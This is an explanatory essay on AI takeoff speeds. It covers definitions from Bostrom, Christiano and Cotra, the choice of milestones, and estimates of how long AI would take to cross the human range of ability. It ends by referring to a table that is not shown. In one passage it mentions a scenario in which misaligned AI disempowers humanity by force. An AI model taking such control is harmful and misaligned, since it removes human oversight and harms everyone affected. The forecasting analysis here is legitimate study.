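# AI takeoff lasting one to ten years: scenarios between a rapid intelligence explosion and a decade at human level

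## What counts as a fast, moderate or slow takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and *takeoff speed* is how long that period lasts. If AI systems could do most office and laboratory thinking about as well as a typical professional, and three years later were far better than the best human experts in every field, the takeoff would have lasted three years. A longer takeoff gives governments, companies and researchers more time to notice what is happening and react.

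How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins. Someone can believe that human-level AI is fifty years away and that the takeoff after it will last a weekend, or that human-level AI is nearly here and the takeoff will last a decade.

The *human range* on a task is the span of ability from an ordinary person or beginner to the best human. In chess, it runs from someone who learned the moves last week to the world champion. AI is *near human level* when it falls within the human range on most cognitive work. Ability is uneven, so a system can be very bad at one task and better than any human at another and still be near human level overall.

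General ability is hard to measure, so researchers often track what goes into it. One such measure is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that computing power in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which together make effective compute grow about 13.5-fold a year. It also estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, released about four years earlier. That increase of five or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) took language models from barely coherent text to fluent answers on almost any subject.

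*Software progress* is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods at a fixed amount of computing power. If software efficiency triples each year, a result that takes 9,000 chips this year takes 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Software progress is central to arguments about takeoff because AI that is good at research could speed it up without waiting for new chip factories. If each improvement made the next one come sooner, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace.

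### Bostrom's three speeds

The standard division of takeoffs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff starts when the ability of the most advanced AI system reaches the "human baseline", the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It later passes the "civilization baseline", the combined ability of all humanity. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond the civilization baseline.

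For Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, gives the same ranges. In his book, though, Bostrom gives them as examples, with "such as" before each one. He draws no exact line between "years" and "decades", so a ten-year takeoff falls on the border between moderate and slow.

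Bostrom's categories were meant to sort takeoffs by what people could do while one was under way. In a fast takeoff, nobody has time to deliberate, and everything depends on preparations already in place. In a moderate takeoff, people have some chance to respond, but only with the institutions and tools they already have. They cannot test different approaches or solve hard coordination problems, and a small group might keep the takeoff secret. In a slow takeoff, there is time to try one policy after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties and build new infrastructure. A decade is the longest moderate takeoff by duration, but judged by what people could do, it looks more like a short example of a slow takeoff. Ten years is enough to train two successive cohorts of doctoral students, and to repeal a bad law and write a better one.

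Bostrom thought the slow scenario improbable, and the reasoning starts from a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much a system resists improvement. If *I* is intelligence, *E* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance, then d*I*/d*t* = *E*/*R*. Bostrom calls this expression "merely qualitative" because there are no agreed units for intelligence or design effort, but it helps show what would keep AI at human level for a long time.

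- If humans supply a constant effort and resistance is constant, ability rises by the same amount each year.
- If AI supplies the effort in proportion to its own ability (*E* = *cI*) and resistance is constant, ability grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 × *R*/*c* years.
- If AI supplies the effort but resistance rises in step with ability, the two cancel, and ability again rises by the same amount each year.
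- If resistance falls as ability rises, growth is faster than exponential.

So for AI to stay in the human range for long, either effort has to stop growing or resistance has to rise about as fast as effort does. Resistance often rises because people usually make the easy improvements first. But it can also fall. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at the edges, hard in the middle and easy again near the end, and argues that resistance to improving machine intelligence could be low just as AI reaches human level. The speed of takeoff therefore depends partly on how resistance changes around that point, which the formula cannot determine.

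Other writers use the same labels for different lengths of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days and a slow one years or decades, and they have no middle category. Bostrom would therefore call both a six-month and a five-year takeoff "moderate", while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first "fast" and the second "slow". Stating the number of years is safer.

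### Three takeoffs from the middle of the range

*About one to two years.* Two papers on the deliberate slowing of AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), use an estimate of 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate covers the time from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company, to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It assumes full speed, with no regulation and no change in how a company divides up its computing power. If a company stopped needing its programmers one January, its models would outdo the leading chemists, economists and lawyers by the summer of the following year, while much of the legislation drafted in response was still in committee.

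In a takeoff of about three to five years, AI speeds up AI research, but chips, experiments and training time limit how fast it can go. The researcher Tom Davidson's central estimate falls in this range. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that. A government would have roughly one electoral term to respond. People would see a series of models, each good enough to disrupt some line of work, and could learn something from one model's failures before the model two generations later arrived.

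In a takeoff lasting most of a decade, the feedback from AI to AI research weakens early. This happens in some simulations of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), where the intelligence explosion fizzles out and AI reaches superintelligence only after computing power has grown further. For perhaps eight years, AI might be better than most scientists at parts of their job and worse at the rest, with a great many copies running at once. It would improve at roughly the pace that people build chip factories and power stations.

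### Fast is not the same as sudden

A takeoff is fast or slow depending on its total length, and sudden or gradual depending on whether ability rises in large jumps. All four combinations are possible, but people often confuse the two distinctions. Alexander uses Mount Everest to show that a gradual takeoff can still be fast. The mountain's face is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is very steep.

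| | Fast (about a year) | Slow (about a decade) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | A slightly better model appears every month, and after twelve of them AI is far past the best humans. | A slightly better model appears every few months, and AI takes ten years to climb from ordinary professional to beyond the best. |
| **Sudden** | Researchers find one missing component, and the next model is far beyond the last. | AI stays at one level for years, jumps, and stays again; a few such jumps over ten years take it past the best humans. |

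*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump, well above what the earlier trend would imply. It gives the example of whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, which might cause such a jump because getting 99 percent of the way to a working copy would presumably yield far less than 99 percent of a mind's abilities.

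The same work distinguishes jumps from intelligence explosions, which are runaway feedback loops, and uses the distinction to classify some well-known views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, expects both an explosion and a jump around human level. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects an explosion without a jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but he still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months once the technology matures.

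Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "slow takeoff", which Christiano's side of the argument used to mean something closer to "gradual". The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. If weaker AI systems already have large effects, the world starts to change earlier, so a "slow" takeoff can bring upheaval sooner than a "fast" one that comes with little warning. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* avoids the ambiguity by using both "slow" for the length and "continuous" for the shape.

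### Ability and its effects

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly its effects on the world grow. An AI that could do all of a country's accounting, for example, would have no effect on accountancy until firms used it. Either takeoff could be faster than the other. AI could become superhuman in a year while regulation and safety worries keep it out of the economy for decades. Or people might adopt more advanced AI with less delay than they did earlier AI, in which case its effects would grow faster than its abilities. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds back nearly all economic effects until misaligned AI disempowers humanity by force.

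Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* gives the best-known definition based on effects. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The world economy now grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 24 years. If growth jumped straight from 3 percent to 100 percent, output would have grown only about 13 percent over the preceding four years, and the takeoff would count as fast. If output doubled over four years and then again over the next year, the takeoff would count as slow, even though the world economy would have quadrupled in five years. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can easily be moderate by Bostrom's.

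Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between one doubling time and the next. With doublings that take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2, so Davidson treats 2 or less as slow takeoff and 4 or more as fast. In the historical data Davidson uses, the doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of roughly 2 to 3. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the invention of agriculture. On this measure, a fast takeoff would be a sharper acceleration than the Industrial Revolution.

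World output has weaknesses as a measure of takeoff speed. In a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that growth might stay near 5 percent a year until the world ends abruptly, with no four-year doubling or years of visible upheaval first. He accepted that a slightly weaker AI will precede any very powerful one, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but nobody could have run anything on it at that point.

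*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a milder objection. Suppose the part of the economy driven by AI starts at 0.1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. World growth is then about 4 percent in the first year, 12 in the second, 80 in the third and more than 400 in the fourth. It accelerates even though the AI sector grows at a constant rate, because that sector goes from being too small to notice to making up most of the economy.

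Output can also mislead because it may lag behind AI capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters rely too heavily on GDP. Davidson does use it, but concedes that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do. In his own model, even unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stay the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some people are particularly worried about rapid gains inside laboratories with slow diffusion outside, since outsiders would see little until companies chose to release something.

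Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a measure tied more closely to what AI would let people build. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, compared with the average pace that human scientists and engineers have kept over the last 20 years or so. Cotra describes three possible outcomes.

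In the *fast* picture, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. It then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. In the *slow* picture, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the feedback loop is complete only once machines run the whole chain of industry behind AI too. Progress is therefore more gradual, and people see physical signs of it before AI fully automates science. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years of that automation. In the third picture, *no takeoff at all*, automated research speeds progress up modestly or only keeps it from stagnating. Cotra attributes this picture to most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival.

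How much AI speeds up technological progress affects how much power a lead in AI gives a country. If a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons, the country that had it could probably dictate to everyone else. If progress ran at only one and a half times the old pace, six months would bring nine months of progress at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which is more than ten years of progress per calendar year. They expect mathematics and computer science to move faster than that, and particle physics and drug development to move slower.

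A takeoff that is slow when measured by AI ability might still be quite fast by Cotra's yardstick. If AI stayed near human level for ten years but companies could run a hundred million copies of a competent engineer, physical technology might advance rapidly while the ability of any single system barely improved.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Davidson calls the start and end points of a takeoff "pretty arbitrary", and choosing different ones can change its length more than most of the factors people argue about. Here is an invented history of AI, with milestones that forecasters use.

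| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn doing them |
| 3 | Automated Coder |
| 3.5 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI |
| 4 | TED-AI |
| 5 | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in the AI Futures Project's sense |

The length of a takeoff depends on which milestones one measures between. The same scenario takes one year from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, six months from SAR to TED-AI, and five years from the 20-percent mark to ASI. Even in year five, AI would not have reached Bostrom's strong superintelligence, which means outthinking all of humanity combined. The AI Futures Project sets a much lower bar for ASI, which AI meets once its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

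The length of the takeoff also depends on what "readily" means in the first row. Davidson means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. If "readily" also covered tasks that AI could do only after offices spent years reorganizing around it, year 0 would come earlier and the takeoff would again be longer.

"AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is the least clear starting point for measuring a takeoff. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a mild version of it, which makes the passage from AGI to superintelligence look longer to them. The end point is no clearer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about the time remaining, including AI taking over AI research, some effect in the physical world,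 and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts SAR for 2027 and gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which implies that the gap between the two could be well under a year. Someone who expects a five-year takeoff from the first broadly useful AI to superintelligence could fully agree with that forecast, because the two periods have different start and end points.

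Whether AI could spend a decade near human level is best judged by the time between when it enters the human range on most cognitive work and when it passes the top of that range. TED-AI is a fair marker for the end of this period, but the Automated Coder is a poor marker for the start, since AI may well match an ordinary professional at most kinds of thinking long before a company can do without human programmers. An estimate of 18 months from the Automated Coder to TED-AI is therefore compatible with AI spending several years in the human range, most of them before the Automated Coder.

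## How much progress would have to slow for AI to stay near human level for ten years

The time AI spends near human level depends on how wide the human range is and how fast AI moves through it. Effective compute gives a common unit for both. Say that matching the best humans takes *W* orders of magnitude more effective compute than matching ordinary ones, and that the effective compute behind the best AI grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year. Then:

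years in the human range = *W* ÷ *g*

If matching the world's best tax lawyer needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as matching an ordinary one, *W* is 3. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, *g* is 1, and AI goes from matching the ordinary lawyer to matching the best in three years. For this to take ten years, growth in effective compute would have to slow to a doubling each year.

### At a constant rate

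In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade, so *g* was about 1. Growth now looks faster. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for software. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of about fifty-fold a year, so *g* is about 1.7.

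The widths in this table are assumptions. The slowdown is the factor by which progress would have to slow for AI to stay in the range for ten years.

| Assumed width (*W*) | Stay at *g* = 1 | Slowdown needed | Stay at *g* = 1.7 | Slowdown needed | Yearly growth that gives ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 10× | 0.6 years | 17× | 1.3× |
| 3 | 3 years | 3.3× | 1.8 years | 5.7× | 2× |
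| 6 | 6 years | 1.7× | 3.5 years | 2.8× | 4× |

The figure of 1.7 could easily be wrong. Epoch AI gives an 80 percent chance that software progress is between 2 and 50 times a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, *g* would be between 1.0 and 2.4, and a width of 3 would last between 15 months and three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates of software progress, all around three or four times a year, which put *g* at 1.2 or 1.3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would put it at about 2.5, but it measures how much less compute later models need to match an ability level that earlier ones had already reached.

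Slowing only one source of growth would not be enough at most of these widths. If software stopped improving but training compute kept growing fivefold a year, AI would still cross three orders of magnitude in a little over four years and six in less than nine. If training compute stopped growing but software kept improving tenfold a year, the same crossings would take three and six years. They could take longer in this second case, because some software improvements help more in larger training runs and might fade if the runs stopped growing.

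### If the rate changes along the way

Progress is unlikely to stay at a constant rate for a decade. It might slow as chips or easy ideas run short, or speed up as AI does more of the research.

Suppose it fades. The rate starts at *g* and shrinks continuously at *d* a year, so that after *t* years it is *g*e^(−*dt*). Adding up all the progress since the start gives:

total progress after *t* years = (*g* ÷ *d*) × (1 − e^(−*dt*))

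If the human-level range spans three orders of magnitude of effective compute and progress starts at one order of magnitude per year, AI would stay in that range for ten years only if *d* were about 0.32, which means the rate of progress would halve about every 2.2 years. By the end of the decade, progress would have slowed to 4 percent of its original speed, and effective compute would be growing by about 10 percent a year instead of tenfold.

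The total can never exceed *g* ÷ *d*, however long one waits. If that limit is below *W*, AI never gets out of the human range. For a width of 3 and a starting rate of 1, small differences in how fast progress fades have very large effects:

| The rate halves every | Time AI spends in the human range |
|---|---|
| (it stays constant) | 3 years |
| 6.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
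| 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 2.2 years | 10 years |
| 2.1 years | 14 years |
| 2.0 years | forever |

If progress fades in this way, only a narrow range of fade rates would keep AI near human level for ten years. A slightly sharper fade would leave it stuck for good, so anyone who expects a ten-year stay should also take that possibility seriously. At the late-2026 rate of 1.7, the rate would have to halve every 1.2 years.

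A wider range makes a ten-year stay less of a coincidence. If *W* is 6, the rate only has to halve about every six years if *g* starts at 1, or every 2.6 years if *g* starts at 1.7.

If the rate of progress doubles every year, total progress after *t* years is *g* × (2^*t* − 1) ÷ 0.69, where *g* is the starting rate. With a starting rate of 1, AI crosses a human range of width 3 in about 1.6 years, and doubling the width to 6 adds only nine months. When progress accelerates this fast, AI covers most of the distance near the end, so people who disagree by a factor of two about the width of the human range should still expect similar takeoffs.

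### The same calculation with benchmark scores

The same calculation can be done with a direct measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

If the human range is 30 points wide, AI crosses it in about 2.1 years at that pace. For AI to stay in the range for ten years, progress would have to slow almost fivefold, to 3 points a year. Models without the reasoning step improved by 6 points a year, so even if progress fell back to that rate, AI would still cross the range in only five years.

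This version of the calculation does not need an estimate of *g*, but it still requires assumptions about where ordinary and outstanding humans fall on the scale, and the 30-point width is another assumption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, models each order of magnitude of effective compute as adding a fixed number of ECI points, so the 30-point band can be compared with the widths above. If 14 points and 1.7 orders of magnitude both correspond to a year of progress, each order of magnitude adds about 8 points, and the band is about 3.6 orders of magnitude wide. If *g* is 1 instead of 1.7, the band is about 2.1 orders of magnitude wide.

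### The case that the human range is narrow

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* makes the best-known argument for a small *W*. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long line of intelligence, with the two humans almost touching. People picture a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein, because they spend their lives dealing with other people. But a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and whatever made Einstein special came from minor genetic adjustments at most.

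Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. A forecaster might then predict that it would reach the level of the average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI could instead match the average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2.

Brain size offers a way to quantify this argument. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Davidson makes a similar comparison using synapses, the connections between brain cells, of which humans have about three times as many. Chimpanzees probably could not do even 20 percent of human jobs, however well they were prepared, while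 humans can do all of them. So perhaps AI needs to become only three times larger to go from doing less than 20 percent of human jobs to doing all of them. Developers usually increase training data in step with model size, so a model three times larger also gets about three times the data, and training it takes about nine times the computing power, or roughly one order of magnitude more. At the late-2026 rate, AI would make that gain in seven months.

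However, language models have already tripled in size many times. According to the same supplement, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings, and none of them took AI from useless to better than everyone at everything. A tripling might still have that effect at some point, as it may have for our ancestors, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where that point is for AI. They also note that AI had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so the changes that mattered most for early humans may not matter in the same way for machines.

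tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tries to measure the gap among humans alone. The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people, with a standard deviation of up to 17 percent of the average. Differences in brain volume, which roughly track neuron counts, explain perhaps 5 percent of the variance in intelligence test scores. tickybob asks how much neuron counts would have to vary if they explained all of it. The answer is 4.47 times as much (one divided by the square root of 0.05), which gives a standard deviation of 76 percent. The most intelligent of ten billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the middle, and would have the equivalent of about six times the ordinary number of neurons. A model six times larger needs about 36 times the training compute, so the gap from the median person to a world-historical genius is about 1.5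 orders of magnitude.

tickybob calls this a toy model, and readers quickly found its weak points. One of them, Raphael Roche, objected that people may differ mainly in how their neurons connect, which counting them does not capture. Another, niplav, suggested that the ingredients of intelligence might multiply together instead of adding up. This matters a great deal to the result. If each standard deviation multiplied the effective number of neurons by 1.76, instead of adding 76 percent of the average, the genius would have about 40 times the ordinary number, and the gap would be 3.2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.5. Test scores cannot settle which version is right, because test publishers adjust them to fit a bell curve.

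### The case that it is wide

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* looks at how much people differ in what they can do. In a 1957 study of scientists, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both groups were already selected for ability, so these differences probably understate the full human range. Game-playing programs took decades to get from amateur to world-class level in chess, Go and checkers, which is hard to explain if the human range is narrow.

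AI Impacts points to harmful mutations to explain why nearly identical human brains perform so differently. Each generation picks up new mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people carry varying amounts of damage. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain structure as a living person, but this does not show that it would be easy to build the second from the first. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence for a small *W*.

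Differences in ability between people are also weak evidence that *W* is large. Mutations would produce noticeable differences whether or not intelligence is hard to improve, so the differences reveal little about how hard it is. And *W* measures how much more effective compute the better performance requires, which could be much less than the difference in output. A researcher who produces ten times as many papers might correspond to an AI with two, ten or a thousand times the effective compute.

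Alexander, who found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts' data, tries several ways of reconciling the two. One is that the brain evolved for tasks such as swinging through trees and is very inefficient at chess. He compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that can open only Minecraft, so a child using it has to build a calculator out of blocks. Most people would then play chess with a tiny fraction of their brainpower, and the best players would have found a way to use more. This would make the range of human ability wide in chess but narrow in tasks that suit the brain. Self-driving cars seem to be a counterexample. Driving mostly involves seeing and moving, which brains do very well, but when he wrote in 2017 the cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers.

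He also suggests that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between humans are huge. He imagines a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If steady progress brought AI to the chimpanzee's level in five years, passing Einstein would take about 45 more years.

Alexander argues that takeoff could be fast even if the range of human ability is wide. Evolution made humans out of something like a chimpanzee in a short time, by its standards. If the resulting gain was that large, then intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could therefore both be right, because the human range could be very wide in ability and still take little extra effective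 compute to cross.

### What a tenfold increase buys

More recent work estimates how far AI moves up the range of human ability each time its effective compute grows tenfold, without using the comparison with animals. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, with very large uncertainty.

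In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th. At three standard deviations the rank is about 2,700th, at four it is 63rd, and at five the person would be slightly better than the best in the field. Going from the median to the top therefore means gaining about five standard deviations. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, that takes 4.2 orders of magnitude, or about two and a half years at the late-2026 rate.

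Greenblatt's main evidence is exam results. GPT-4 probably had between 10 and 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored higher by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT (the American law school entrance exam), 0.5 on the SAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. Later gains were similar. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics contest, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. But exams test a small part of what professionals do, and AI may have improved more slowly at the rest.

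Two other comparisons suggest faster gains and a smaller *W*:

- AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, climbed from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. That works out at about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. But comparing two moments in one run can exaggerate the speed, and Greenblatt thinks Go programs generally crossed the human range more slowly.
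- People whose brains are 12 percent larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. It takes about 20 such increases to make a brain ten times larger, which would add up to 6 standard deviations, or 3 if training data has to grow along with the brain. Greenblatt gives this little weight, partly because aging both shrinks brains and lowers scores.

Greenblatt also considers measuring progress by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank by a factor of about 20. Near the top of the human range, this predicts slower progress than counting standard deviations does, so going from 2,700th to first takes about 2.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of about 1.7. Greenblatt expects the slower estimate to be more accurate there, based on how long AI has taken to pass the best humans in the past. Well beyond human ability, he expects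 counting ranks to make progress look too slow.

The answer also depends on which humans mark the bottom of the range. Greenblatt puts the median employee of an AI company about 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field, and the few best researchers there at 4.5. AI would need only 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about 18 months of progress, to get from the median employee's level to that of the best researchers. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* implies a similar distance, about two orders of magnitude from the median expert to the top one. It estimates that a million-fold increase would take AI about three times that far beyond the top expert. The distance would be longer if the range started at a complete beginner.

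*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* uses a different method and gets a much narrower range. On a typical IQ test question, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10 to 90 percent as IQ rises by about 50 points. On a typical AI benchmark, the score rises by the same amount as effective compute grows about tenfold. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. Nearly all humans have IQs between 55 and 145, a 90-point range that AI would then cross in 1.8 orders of magnitude. According to the essay, the true value of a tenfold increase could be anywhere from 25 to 100 points, so the human range could be 0.9 to 3.6 orders of magnitude wide.

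Equating the two curves is a large assumption. One reader objected that benchmark designers choose how hard their questions are, and that nobody publishes a benchmark AI has already mastered. How long AI takes to master a benchmark may therefore reflect those choices as much as anything about intelligence.

The essay also cites a more direct measurement, which suggests that AI would stay near human level for longer. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives AI models IQ questions that are not available online. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that pace, AI would take between four and a half and six years to cross the 90-point band, and the pace would only have to halve for the crossing to take ten. The essay treats this pace as a lower bound, because AI finds some questions much easier than humans do and others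 much harder, so its total score rises more slowly than its ability on any one kind of question. But AI near human level is uneven in this way, so the slower measurement may be more relevant to how long AI stays near human level across most cognitive work.

### Which assumptions matter most

None of these estimates of *W* implies that AI would stay near human level for ten years at the late-2026 rate of progress. The table includes Davidson's estimates of the distance from AI that can do 20 percent of economic tasks to AI that can do all of them. His median is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and his conservative case is 8.

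| Basis for the width | *W* | Stay at *g* = 1.7 | Slowdown needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee and human brains | 1 | 0.6 years | 17× |
| Neuron counts, median person to genius | 1.5 | 0.9 years | 11× |
| IQ 55 to 145, at 50 points per tenfold increase | 1.8 | 1.1 years | 9× |
| Davidson's median | 3.5 | 2.1 years | 5× |
| Median professional to best of two million | 4.2 | 2.5 years | 4× |
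| Davidson's conservative case | 8 | 4.7 years | 2× |

Davidson's conservative case combines the width of 8 orders of magnitude with growth of only half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a takeoff of 16 years. Training compute alone now contributes more growth than that. If it kept growing at today's rate and software made no progress, the same width would take a little over 11 years. On every estimate here, progress would therefore have to slow for AI to stay near human level for a decade, but the slowdown needed ranges from a halving to a near standstill.

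The width depends heavily on how much AI's abilities vary between kinds of work. Suppose AI needs two orders of magnitude to go from an ordinary to an outstanding human level at each kind of work, but reaches the ordinary level at some kinds four orders of magnitude before others. It then needs six orders of magnitude to go from matching ordinary humans at the easiest kind to passing the best humans at the hardest. At the late-2026 rate, going from ordinary to outstanding at one kind of work takes 14 months, and the whole passage takes three and a half years. This is why Davidson's widths, which cover the whole economy, can be so much larger than those based on brains, which treat intelligence as a single quantity. Davidson expects a wide gap because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks and AI seems much better suited to some of them than to others.

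The calculation also assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar gain in ability throughout the range. If AI is held back in many kinds of work by one missing ability, such as long-term memory, it could make little progress for years and then cross the rest of the range quickly once developers added that ability. The average rate would still be *W* divided by the time spent in the range, but nobody could have predicted that time from the rate in the early years.

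## How long machines have taken to pass through the human range on particular tasks

On some tasks, AI has already gone from beginner level to better than any human. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the dates for several of these tasks. For each one, its researchers chose a bottom of the human range (usually a beginner or an untrained adult) and a top (a strong expert or the best human), then looked for the first program to reach each level.

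Chess has the clearest record because its players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against other rated players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. The roboticist Hans Moravec credited a 1957 program with about 800, without giving a source. The program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not show that a program is the stronger player overall, so AI Impacts uses the 2006 date.

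The dates for other games are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, and it ends the crossing in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the crossing from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook won the world title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games and then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), which covers a strategy video game, bases its starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Its end point is also a lower level of play than in the other games, because DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional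 but not the world's best player.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project inspired by AI Impacts' question, adds limit poker, in which the rules fix bet sizes. The table lists limit poker alongside AI Impacts' cases, including two that are not games.

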